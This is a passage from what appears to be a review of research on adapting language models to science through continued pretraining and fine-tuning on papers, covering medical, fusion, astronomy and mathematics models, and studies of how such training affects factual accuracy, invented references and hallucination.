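The first three models never beat their starting models on medical knowledge when they answered prompts freely, but they usually did after fine-tuning. Training on the papers had apparently left something useful in the weights that free-form answers did not bring out, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored facts that they could not use in answers. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. When Meditron-70B could answer only with option letters, it won four of 13 comparisons without examples and lost three, so part of its trouble was the answer format. The fine-tuned comparisons also left out the nine short tests, which have almost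 no training questions. The remaining tests have 500 to 4,183 questions, so they can detect smaller gains.

Training on medical papers did not help models with clinical notes even after fine-tuning, when 68 of 75 comparisons between medical and general models were ties. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and grammatical mistakes and don't read much like journal articles. Fine-tuning also brought both kinds of model to high scores, which left little room for a difference. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA and note that training all the weights might have given a different result. They tested only questions with fixed answers, not tasks such as writing discharge instructions.

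### The fusion model

The fusion study, by Radha and colleagues, has the opposite strengths. They tested written answers to 250 questions from experts and found a large gain, but did not run the control that would show what caused it. They trained their model, Prospero, from an NVIDIA version of Llama with 49 billion weights. The 1.3 million documents for CPT came from arXiv, the US Department of Energy and CORE, a collection of open-access papers. A keyword search selected them as relevant to inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a small fuel capsule until it ignites.

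GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, was used to measure the model's general science knowledge during an intermediate training run. The score fell as the model trained on more fusion text, mainly because it left more questions unanswered. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brought the number of unanswered questions back to zero, and the score recovered. With a better mixture of fine-tuning data, the final Prospero scored nearly 16% higher on GPQA than its base model.

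This recovery is little evidence of what the model learned about fusion, because GPQA covers science in general. Continued pretraining had at least made the model worse at giving answers, and supervised fine-tuning repaired that. Since a model that gives no answer scores nothing, whatever it knows, it is hard to tell from the score how much general science the model had forgotten. Of the 1,048,592 fine-tuning examples, 868,339 were about mathematics and general science and only 180,253 about fusion, and all of them included step-by-step reasoning. One would expect that mixture to produce the GPQA gain with or without the fusion papers.

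Prospero's gain on the fusion questions could have the same source. Three language models graded each answer without knowing which model had written it, and an answer with a critical physics error could get at most 40%. Prospero averaged about 40 points out of 100 and its base model about 30. Prospero did better on 169 questions and worse on 53, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

If the fusion papers had produced most of the gain, the questions most specific to fusion should have improved most. The pattern is mixed.

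| Subject | Questions | Base model | Prospero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | 34 | 33.7 | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Fusion concepts | 31 | 21.1 | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| Ignition and confinement | 27 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 6.4 |
| Interactions of lasers with plasma | 28 | 29.9 | 45.6 | 15.7 |
| Plasma equations | 14 | 40.0 | 64.8 | 24.8 |

Prospero gained slightly less on fusion concepts than on fundamental physics. The gain on lasers and plasma looks more like specialist knowledge. When asked to list the main three-wave instabilities in a plasma, the base model included one that involves four waves, while Prospero gave the correct list. Prospero also correctly answered how much stronger the electrical force between two protons is than the gravitational force. Any physics textbook covers that question, and the base model got it wrong because of an arithmetic mistake.

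Prospero also did worse than the base model on some equally basic problems. When asked for the speed of a shell that accelerates by throwing off mass, the base model derived the standard rocket equation, $u = u_{ex}\ln(M_0/M)$, in two of three attempts. Prospero's answers all lacked the logarithm, in the first attempt because it counted the momentum of the ejected mass twice.

Even a version of Prospero with supervised fine-tuning but no continued pretraining would leave some doubt about where the fusion knowledge came from. Radha and colleagues generated the fusion questions for fine-tuning from papers that were not in the text used for continued pretraining, so fine-tuning added fusion content of its own. A third model, fine-tuned only on the general examples, would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

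Radha and colleagues also tested retrieval. With literature supplied by a search tool, a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4, rose from 34.7 points to between 48 and 50, a larger gain than Prospero had made from training. GPT-5.4, which started at 63.2, gained about one point at most, within the margin of error. They advise other scientists to test what existing models know, and what retrieval adds, before paying for further training.

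### Training the same model with and without the papers

The missing control exists for *SciLitLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a model that reads scientific literature. It started from the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The corpus for continued pretraining had 73,000 textbooks (10 billion tokens), 625,000 papers (2.7 billion) and 11 billion tokens of general text as replay. The team used a small Llama model to repair PDF conversion errors, which took over 5,000 GPU-hours, then removed the quarter of the text that a classifier rated lowest for educational value.

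After continued pretraining, the base models' average score on multiple-choice tests of biology, chemistry, health and materials science rose from 56.2% to 58.8% for the smaller model and from 67.9% to 69.3% for the larger one. The gains are small and reported without error bars, but all eight scores went up.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller base model in the same way with and without continued pretraining. They tested both versions on SciAssess, which covers analysing papers from four sciences, and SciRIFF, which includes extracting facts from passages and checking claims.

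| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | SciAssess | SciRIFF |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own instruct model | 46.5 | 50.3 |
| Base model with the group's SFT | 49.8 | 57.0 |
| Base model with CPT and the same SFT | 51.7 | 60.6 |

CPT added 1.9 and 3.6 points, just over a third of the total improvement on each test. This is the clearest evidence so far that CPT can help when the adapted and unadapted models get the same fine-tuning afterwards. It is weaker evidence that training on papers helps, since textbooks supplied almost four-fifths of the scientific text. Many of the tasks also include the passage containing the answer, so a model can score higher by reading scientific prose more accurately, without remembering more science.

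*OmniScience* (Prabhakar, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a project of the battery company SES AI and NVIDIA, reports a much larger effect. The team trained Llama 3.1 70B on 35 billion tokens of papers, textbooks and other scientific text, which took 128 GPUs about six days. They then fine-tuned it on about 1,000 hard problems with step-by-step solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This version scored 0.72 on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, while Llama fine-tuned on the same problems without CPT scored 0.58. The gap is about 28 questions, or three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

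The control was probably a weak baseline, though, because a base model had to learn both how to answer and how to reason from 1,000 examples. DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama 70B, which started from Meta's instruct model, scored 0.65 without any CPT on scientific papers, closing half the gap. Prabhakar and colleagues take this comparison as further support for CPT because their model still did better, but it also suggests that a stronger fine-tuning stage can replace some of what CPT contributed. Another possible explanation for the gain is overlap between the CPT data and the test. They note that the 1,000 problems had been screened against GPQA, but they describe removing only duplicates and poor text from the 35 billion tokens.

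Llama answered 71% of one set of battery questions correctly, and the finished OmniScience model answered 96%. A language model had written those questions from a sample of the papers used in continued pretraining, and other questions from the same sample went into the fine-tuning. The result shows that the model learned from these papers, but not how well it would do on battery research it had not been trained on.

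In *LitBench*, CPT helped so little that the team advised against it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with only a billion weights on tasks such as choosing which paper another paper cites, with and without CPT on the full text of papers from the same field.

| Task and field | Before training | Fine-tuning only | CPT and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cited paper, biology | 4.4% | 56.4% | 62.5% |
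| Choosing the cited paper, quantum physics | 1.6% | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Choosing the cited paper, robotics | 2.0% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| Predicting whether one paper cites another, biology | 16.2% | 51.8% | 53.7% |
| Predicting whether one paper cites another, quantum physics | 22.3% | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| Predicting whether one paper cites another, robotics | 16.8% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Continued pretraining raised all six scores, but only one rose by more than two points. On writing tasks, such as producing an abstract from an introduction, the similarity between the model's output and the real text hardly changed and sometimes fell.

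Most of the improvement came from learning the task. When the team fine-tuned the model on papers from unrelated fields instead, it still chose the right citation in biology 47.6% of the time. The starting score of 4.4% was worse than random guessing among eleven papers, so the untrained model mostly failed to give a usable answer. The prediction task was a poor test of continued pretraining in two of the fields. If the test questions were split evenly between yes and no, as the training questions were, a score of 50% is no better than guessing. A model with a billion weights may have been too small for the task, regardless of its training data.

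### Papers and mathematical reasoning

The most negative result comes from mathematics. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether adding arXiv papers to a model's training data, a common practice, improves its mathematics. They took a model with 7 billion weights that already specialised in computer code and trained it separately on two collections, for 40 billion tokens each: MathPile, which is more than 85% arXiv papers, and the arXiv part of RedPajama, a public training corpus.

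| Test | Before | After MathPile | After arXiv papers from RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 29.0% | 23.6% | 28.1% |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 12.5% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| Science and mathematics exams (MMLU) | 38.1% | 35.8% | 35.2% |
| Computer-checked proofs (miniF2F) | 21.7% | 16.4% | 11.9% |

The exception was a set of Chinese university entrance questions, on which the score rose by about four points. A smaller model, with 1.3 billion weights, solved about 3% of the school problems both before and after training on 150 billion tokens of papers. It reached 20.5% when trained instead on 150 billion tokens of DeepSeek's own mathematical text, so it could learn from a better corpus.

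Research papers rarely work through elementary problems step by step, so a model that learns to continue them gets little practice at routine working. The DeepSeek team also trained its models almost entirely on papers, without replay or later fine-tuning, so forgetting may explain some of the losses. The team cautions that it did not test larger models or papers mixed with other text. The result dates from early 2024 and from models that could barely do the tasks, so we can't conclude from it what papers would add to a much stronger model today.

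### When a gain survives

Gains from CPT tend to be larger when the test resembles the training text. Training on medical papers helped a little with medical exams but not with clinical notes. The effect is clearer with fine-tuning data. When Li and colleagues added SciRIFF's training questions to general instructions, the SciRIFF score rose by 5.5 points and the SciAssess score fell by 0.3. AstroSage's fine-tuning questions also closely resemble its multiple-choice test. Such gains may still be useful to a researcher who wants the kind of answer the model was trained to give, but they are limited evidence of how it would perform on other tasks.

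A weak starting model also has more room to improve. On medical knowledge, BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that won more comparisons than it lost both with and without examples in the prompt. It was built from an early Mistral model that Jeong and colleagues describe as fairly poor in absolute terms. On clinical notes, though, it lost more often than it won. After fine-tuning, the two medical models based on Llama 3 won three of eight comparisons on medical knowledge, while the three based on Llama 2 and trained mainly on papers won nine of twelve. Li and colleagues' smaller model gained 2.6 points and their larger one gained 1.4. Size alone does not determine the gain, because AstroSage gained about as much at 70 billion weights as at 8 billion, and the tiny *LitBench* model gained little.

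All the medical models in the study were built from general models released in 2023 and 2024. General models have improved greatly since then, and even then the general Llama 3 8B beat Meditron-70B on a leaderboard cited by Jeong and colleagues. If the trend from Llama 2 to Llama 3 has continued, CPT on public medical papers would now add even less, but the study didn't test this.

General models have probably already been trained on much of the public literature, since open collections often used to train them include PubMed articles. Text that has never been public, such as a hospital's own notes or a laboratory's records of failed experiments, is more promising because it contains facts that a general model can't have learned. Radha and colleagues expect CPT and SFT to play an important role in such proprietary fields, but Prospero and most of the other models compared here were trained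 on open literature.

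## Fluent style, confidence and invented facts

Most of the tests in medicine and astronomy had the model choose from a fixed set of answers, but scientists usually ask such a model to write. Readers are less likely to notice a false statement if it is worded the way a specialist would word it.

When AstroLLaMA continued the Magellanic Stream abstract, continued pretraining (CPT) made its invented facts more believable but no truer. From the same opening, LLaMA-2 invented a stream of stars 100 kiloparsecs away, 100 parsecs wide, 1,000 parsecs long and 1,000 times as massive as the Magellanic Clouds. An astronomer would distrust such round numbers. AstroLLaMA gave its invented stream less round figures, with error bars, which in a real abstract show how precise a measurement was, but nobody had measured this stream. GPT-4 proposed a way to search for the stars and reported no results. Nguyen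 and colleagues found its text too generic, but it contained no false measurements.

The AstroLLaMA paper calls the model's count of candidate stars from one survey "notably inaccurate" and cautions researchers who build on the model that it can generate "inaccurate data and measurements". The planned remedy was to train on full papers, which contain more real measurements but also give a model many more examples of what a measurement looks like.

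### Preferences level off before exam scores

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, measured whether models learn style or facts first during continued pretraining. They trained each of eight instruct models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, for one pass over 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They saved 18 versions of each model during training and merged each version with the original instruct model before testing it.

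One test consisted of multiple-choice medical questions in German. In the other, the trained version and the original each answered 216 open medical prompts, and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, picked the better answer or declared a tie. Doll and colleagues turned these verdicts into a preference score. To compare how fast the two scores rose, they fitted each with a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off:

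$$y(x) = y_0 + (A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the level the curve approaches, and $\tau$ sets the speed. The score has made 90% of its gain when $e^{-x/\tau}$ falls to 0.1, at $x = \tau\ln 10$, or about $2.3\,\tau$. Doll and colleagues discarded curves that fitted poorly, because a score that hardly moves has no meaningful speed.

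The preference score reached 90% of its gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy did so after 3.5 billion. On curves with these medians, accuracy has reached only about two-thirds of its gain by 1.7 billion tokens.

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Doll and colleagues had it rate the same answers on five qualities. In the older Qwen generation, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept rising to the end of training. In the newer generation, all five ratings changed much less. The factuality ratings are limited by GPT-5-mini's medical knowledge, but they followed the multiple-choice scores closely.

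Another check used no judge at all. Doll and colleagues pooled all the answers from one version of a model, counted how often each token occurred, and compared these frequencies with the original model's. If $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the two frequencies of token $t$, and $M(t)$ is their average, the difference is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}.$$

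This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two sets of answers share no tokens. It reached 90% of its total change after a median of 1.9 billion tokens, nearly as early as the preference score. The vocabulary of the answers therefore settled early. But the measure ignores word order, and new content also brings new words, so it can't show that the early change was only in style.

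The difference in speed is also uncertain. Only six models had usable curves for both scores, and preference levelled off first in five of them. The median difference was 1.5 billion tokens, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.9 billion and a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Doll and colleagues call it a consistent tendency. The result comes from one family of models trained on German web pages, so some of the early gain may come from better German. That gain would not occur when a model trained mostly on English is trained further on English papers.

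A stricter test of content, HealthBench, supports their interpretation. It scores answers against criteria written by physicians. On 180 German conversations from HealthBench, most of them machine-translated, only two of the eight models scored higher than their originals, the two with the clearest multiple-choice gains. Two others, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, scored lower than their originals, even though the judge preferred their answers to those of the originals.

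A group that stops continued pretraining when a judge no longer sees an improvement may therefore stop too early. AstroLLaMA was trained on about 230 million tokens, counting repeats. The figures for German medicine may not apply to astronomy abstracts, but if they do even roughly, that was too little text to take the model far beyond the early gains in style.

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect, according to *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026). Porwal and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model's answers averaged 86 words and 2.4 of the library's specialist terms, compared with 48 words and 1.6 terms in the reference answers. The model used more terms because its answers were longer, and per word it used slightly fewer than the references did. Its recall of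 new information about the library remained limited.

### SciFactCheck

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared scientific models with the general models they were built on, using free-form writing tasks. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, 500 from each of five fields: engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social and behavioural sciences, and the arts and humanities. Each prompt names a concept, usually the subject of a survey article with more than 100 citations. The arts and humanities concepts came from an encyclopedia of philosophy.

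Abu Ahmad and colleagues used four kinds of measurement to test 18 models: seven scientific models, the seven general models paired with them, two Llama 2 chat models and two commercial models. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on a given concept, then listed references for it.

To measure supported claims, a program split each paragraph into single statements and retrieved the five passages in the survey article most relevant to each one. A small language model then classified each statement as supported or unsupported by those passages. The score is the share of supported statements, with a penalty for short answers. A true statement that the survey doesn't mention counts as unsupported. For eight of the models, the group also checked statements against web search results.

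Another program rated the certainty of each sentence's wording from 1 to 6, so that "may reduce" scores lower than "reduces". The group also averaged the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.

For references, a program looked up each title in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications, and accepted it if a registered title matched by at least 90%. If a model lists $n$ references and $v$ of them exist, the score combines the share that exist, $v/n$, with how close $v$ comes to five, the median number of references in the study. When $v$ is five or less, the result simplifies to

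$$\text{score} = \frac{2v}{n+5}.$$

One real reference out of six gives 0.18.

| Median | General models | Scientific models | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, checked against the survey | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Supported claims, checked on the web | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Certainty of wording (1 to 6) | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Average log-probability of own tokens | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |
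| Valid references | 0.182 | 0 | 0.22 |

The scientific models made fewer supported claims, gave fewer valid references and had lower confidence in the tokens they generated, but they worded their claims slightly more firmly. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific fine-tuning, as currently practised, makes models less reliable.

All the differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of paragraphs in each group, even a tiny difference would be. The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A reader comparing two paragraphs would hardly notice an effect size of 0.15. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random paragraph from a general model would have more supported claims than one from a scientific model about 54% of the time.

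### What the pairs show

The individual pairs differ more than the medians suggest. The table gives averages, with the original model's score first. The last column converts the average log-probability into the typical probability a model gave its own tokens.

| Original and scientific model | Supported claims | Valid references | Probability of own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652, 0.598 | 0.250, 0.212 | 89%, 84% |
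| Qwen2.5 14B, SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667, 0.604 | 0.323, 0.278 | 89%, 90% |
| Qwen3 8B, S1-Base 8B | 0.671, 0.605 | 0.274, 0.164 | 91%, 87% |
| Qwen3 32B, S1-Base 32B | 0.660, 0.608 | 0.373, 0.231 | 86%, 90% |
| Tulu 2 7B, SciTulu 7B | 0.627, 0.632 | 0.059, 0.013 | 85%, 80% |
| Tulu 2 70B, SciTulu 70B | 0.656, 0.655 | 0.300, 0.177 | 81%, 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenScholar 8B | 0.650, 0.628 | 0.400, 0.327 | 70%, 69% |

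Supported claims fell by five to seven points in the four Qwen pairs and by two points for OpenScholar. They stayed the same for both SciTulu models. On the web check, which covered three of the pairs, OpenScholar did better than its original model, SciLitLLM 7B did worse and SciTulu 70B did nearly the same.

SciLitLLM and S1-Base, the models with the largest drops, were the only ones that went through both stages of the usual recipe, CPT on papers and then supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SciTulu had only fine-tuning, and OpenScholar had fine-tuning and works with a search system. This could mean that training on papers harms factual writing, but a lack of instruction training could explain SciLitLLM's drop just as well. SciLitLLM started from Qwen2.5's base models, which have none of Alibaba's own instruction training, whereas SciFactCheck compares it with Alibaba's instruct models. SciFactCheck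 has no control like the one that SciLitLLM's developers ran for their reading tasks.

SciLitLLM 7B also wrote shorter answers than its original model, averaging 112 words against 136, so the penalty for short answers may have lowered its score more. S1-Base 32B made about 30 claims per paragraph, five more than its original model, and a paragraph with more claims is more likely to go beyond what one survey covers.

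The check may be the weakest part of the evidence. Sonar, a commercial Perplexity model that searches the web, scored 0.580 on supported claims, the lowest of all 18 models. It probably often wrote true things that the survey did not contain, since a model that looks things up is unlikely to be the least accurate.

A test with human experts gives more reason for doubt. Two people with degrees in the relevant field judged each of 958 claims from Sonar and GPT-4o-mini. They often disagreed even about which claims were specific enough to check. Their agreement on whether a claim was supported had a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The web check's agreement with the experts was about as high, at 0.27, perhaps because the experts saw the same search results. The check against the survey, which produced the main result, reached only 0.05. None of the claims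 came from a scientific model, so we don't know whether the checks work equally well for both kinds of model.

### Tone and confidence

Abu Ahmad and colleagues describe the scientific models as less confident internally and more assertive in language. They suggest that fine-tuning on papers teaches the firm tone of scientific prose without the knowledge that should justify it. Only two of the seven pairs, S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B, clearly fit this description. In the three largest pairs, the scientific models gave their own tokens higher probabilities than the originals gave theirs. Both SciLitLLM models worded their claims less firmly than their paired Qwen models.

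Part of the gap in token probability comes from the choice of models. The general group includes the two Llama 2 chat models, which have no directly paired scientific model and have unusually high token probabilities, at 91% and 92%. Without them, the difference between the group averages shrinks by more than half. A low token probability may also reflect either uncertainty about a fact or only that the same fact could be worded in several ways.

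A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. SciFactCheck shows no correlation between certainty of wording and the share of supported claims across 15,000 paragraphs from six models, although it doesn't test calibration claim by claim.

### References that do not exist

The results for references are more consistent, with every scientific model scoring below the model it was trained from. Galactica's users complained of invented papers in 2022. Models of every kind in SciFactCheck still produced them, and even Sonar averaged only 0.451.

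The scientific models' median of zero means that at least half of their reference lists contained no references that could be confirmed in CrossRef. But SciTulu 7B lowers the group's results, because it averaged 0.2 references per prompt and tended to copy the two examples in the instructions. Four of the seven models had medians above zero. SciLitLLM 14B had a median of 0.2, the same as the original model.

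A model can also score low because it listed fewer references, rather than because it invented a larger share of them. SciTulu 70B listed 2.1 on average, while Tulu 2 70B listed 5.1. S1-Base 32B gave no usable reference for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with only three for the model it was trained from. The formula scores a model that declines to cite anything no higher than one that makes up five papers, although a scientist would much prefer the first.

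Model size mattered more than specialisation. Tulu 2 went from 0.059 at 7 billion weights to 0.300 at 70 billion, a bigger change than in any of the seven pairs.

The reference check is more reliable than the check on claims. A person looked up 115 references from two models and found that the program had classified 90% of them correctly. It accepted eight that did not exist and rejected three that did. But of the 35 references in the sample that the group counted as real, ten had nothing to do with the concept, and all ten were in the arts and humanities.

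### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

SciFactCheck doesn't show why scientific models would become less accurate. One cause its developers suggest is that fine-tuning makes a model answer questions about facts it has never learned, which may train it to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and first checked which answers the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different solved examples, then collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. For example, the model placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and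 Texas, but never in Hubbard County, the dataset's answer. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. None of the tested facts appeared in the fine-tuning questions, so the model had to answer from what it had learned before fine-tuning. They stopped training one version of each model when it scored best on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, and trained the other for 50 passes, until it had learned every training example.

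| Fine-tuning questions | All test questions: early stop / 50 passes | Test questions the base model always got right: early stop / 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model always right | 40.5% / 40.0% | 98.7% / 98.4% |
| Base model sometimes right | 43.6% / 43.2% | 98.4% / 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% / 41.8% | 98.0% / 95.5% |
| Unknown to the base model | 37.5% / 25.8% | 95.6% / 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had previously always answered correctly.

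Gekhman and colleagues summarised all their runs in one equation:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u .$$

Here $k$ is the share of the fine-tuning set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact thus hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. The harm also extended to kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning set, but it was smaller there.

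The worst case is far from normal practice. With the natural mixture, the result after 50 passes was only 1.7 points worse than with early stopping. The experiment used one model and answers of a few words, so it provides little direct evidence about models that write paragraphs.

The result is relevant to the order of the two stages, because if CPT teaches a model the papers' facts first, fewer of the fine-tuning questions will be about unknown facts. But a model often can't answer questions about a fact it has read in only one wording, and such a fact would still count as unknown here. The result might also explain why SciTulu's supported claims did not fall. Much of its scientific fine-tuning consists of questions about a passage in the prompt, which a model can answer without learning new facts.

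### How the damage spreads

Later experiments confirmed the effect in other models and looked for its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In their main experiment, on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts.

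They compared three explanations: the model might have learned to answer without knowing, run out of capacity to store facts, or stored the new facts in a way that disturbed similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names that resembled real cities, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. With 10,000 new facts, its score on real places fell by 10.3 points after learning the city-like names and by 2.1 after learning the codes. Names that were part city and part code had an effect between the two. With a million new facts, the score fell by 39 points for the city-like names and by at most 4 for the codes.

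A habit of answering without knowledge, or a shortage of capacity, should have caused harm with either kind of name. The result therefore favours interference between similar names, and counts against the explanation that Gekhman and colleagues preferred in 2024. If it holds for astronomy, catalogue names would be especially prone to this interference. NGC 4051 and NGC 4151 are different galaxies whose names differ by one digit, so learning a new black hole mass for one could disturb what a model knows about the other, though nobody has tested this.

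Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained a model on invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They then fine-tuned it on data in which all the birth years were new to the model and everything else was known. Its accuracy on other people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while its accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only one to three points. The model did better when the fine-tuning data also included some known birth years.

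Some of AstroSage-8B's fine-tuning questions ask for a paper's first author given its arXiv number. These may be a case of this kind, since almost all of the pairings were probably new to the model. Dang's result suggests that training on them could have made the model less accurate about authors in general, but de Haan's group did not test for that.

Dang and colleagues also examined the model's internal workings and found that, after training on new facts, it gave less weight to the person's name in a question and more to the surrounding words. Errors therefore spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions that were worded similarly but had a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

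CPT causes this damage too. When Dang and colleagues joined the questions and answers into plain text and used CPT, training on new birth years lowered accuracy on other birth years from 65.5% to 56.0%. When they used smaller batches, so that the same text produced more updates, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 1.9%. They conclude that the number of updates matters most. Papers are more varied than lists of questions, so CPT on real literature may do less damage. *How do language models learn facts?* reports similar damage in models trained on invented biographies. Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the models' knowledge of the old ones, while the new facts took longer to learn. Replaying the old biographies helped only in part.

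### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedies are to stop training early or to remove the unknown facts from the training data. Both keep the model accurate by not teaching it anything new, which is little use to a group that fine-tunes to add knowledge. Filtering AstroSage's 8.8 million questions would also take a lot of computation. At 170 answers per question, the model would have to generate about 1.5 billion answers, and a program would have to grade explanations instead of single names. A group could still test a sample to estimate how much of its data is new to the model.

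Dang and colleagues kept the new facts but finished training with known ones. When the last 20% of the examples were known facts, accuracy on other questions nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. The same examples helped less when mixed in at random. The method worked even when the known facts left out one of the four attributes, so it does more than reteach particular answers.

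Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They fine-tuned the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\rm KL}\!\left(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the answers, and $D_{\rm KL}$ measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The model learned almost as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. On Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, the drop was 1.7 points instead of 7.4. LoRA did little to protect the old facts. Training only the attention layers protected them, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

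None of these methods teaches a model to recognise what it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues tried to teach this by replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half of the fine-tuning questions were unknown, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered every question. More training did not lower this accuracy. The model withheld some answers it would have got right, so its correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, but its wrong answers fell much further, from 57% to 22%.

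## Solving open-ended scientific problems

A model usually needs only one fact to answer a recall question. To solve a problem with several steps, it also has to work out which facts apply, combine them, and carry each result correctly into the next step. A short example comes from the 2026 USA Astronomy and Astrophysics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Given that geysers on Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn, throw out water at 400 metres per second, students had to determine whether the water escapes the moon's gravity and, if so, whether it stays in orbit around Saturn or ends up orbiting the Sun.

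The problem gives the moon's radius ($R$ = 250 km), its surface gravity ($g$ = 0.11 m/s²), its distance from Saturn ($a = 2.4\times10^{8}$ m) and Saturn's mass ($M_S = 5.7\times10^{26}$ kg). It also gives the thickness and density of the ice, which this part doesn't require.

| Step | Result | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the formula for escape speed | $\sqrt{2GM/R}$ | Fact |
| Notice that the moon's mass $M$ is missing, but that $g = GM/R^2$ can replace it | $\sqrt{2gR}$ | Reasoning |
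| Put in the numbers | 235 m/s, so the water escapes | Arithmetic |
| Notice that the water shares the moon's motion around Saturn | Its speed relative to Saturn decides the rest | Reasoning |
| Recall the speed of a circular orbit, $\sqrt{GM_S/a}$, and that escape takes $\sqrt{2}$ times as much | 12.6 km/s and 17.8 km/s | Fact |
| Try the case most favourable to escape, a jet pointing forward along the orbit | At most 13.0 km/s, so the water stays with Saturn | Reasoning |

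A multiple-choice question could test either formula, but it would not show whether a model can identify the moon's own motion as relevant. Small error rates also compound over several steps. If a model gets each of the six steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves the whole problem 53% of the time. Perfect accuracy on the two factual steps would raise that only to 66%.

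A model can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. If it leaves out the orbital motion and compares 400 m/s with 17.8 km/s, it still concludes that the water does not escape Saturn. A grader therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

There is some evidence that small models have more trouble with long derivations than with advanced subjects. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 7 billion weights on three sets of problems. Its accuracy was 39.4% on the set whose reference solutions averaged about 2,700 characters, 26.7% on the set averaging 3,300, and 0.3% on the set averaging 4,600. But in the easiest set, it solved 48.7% of the problems on postgraduate topics and only 33.0% of those on advanced undergraduate topics. A language model wrote the problems, and it may have simplified the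 postgraduate ones to compensate for their harder subject.

### Astronomy olympiad problems

Lama and colleagues collected 300 problems and parts of problems from the 2017 to 2026 olympiads and gave 14 models the 204 without pictures. They prompted each model once per item for a concise answer with only the essential reasoning. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the reference solution and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0.

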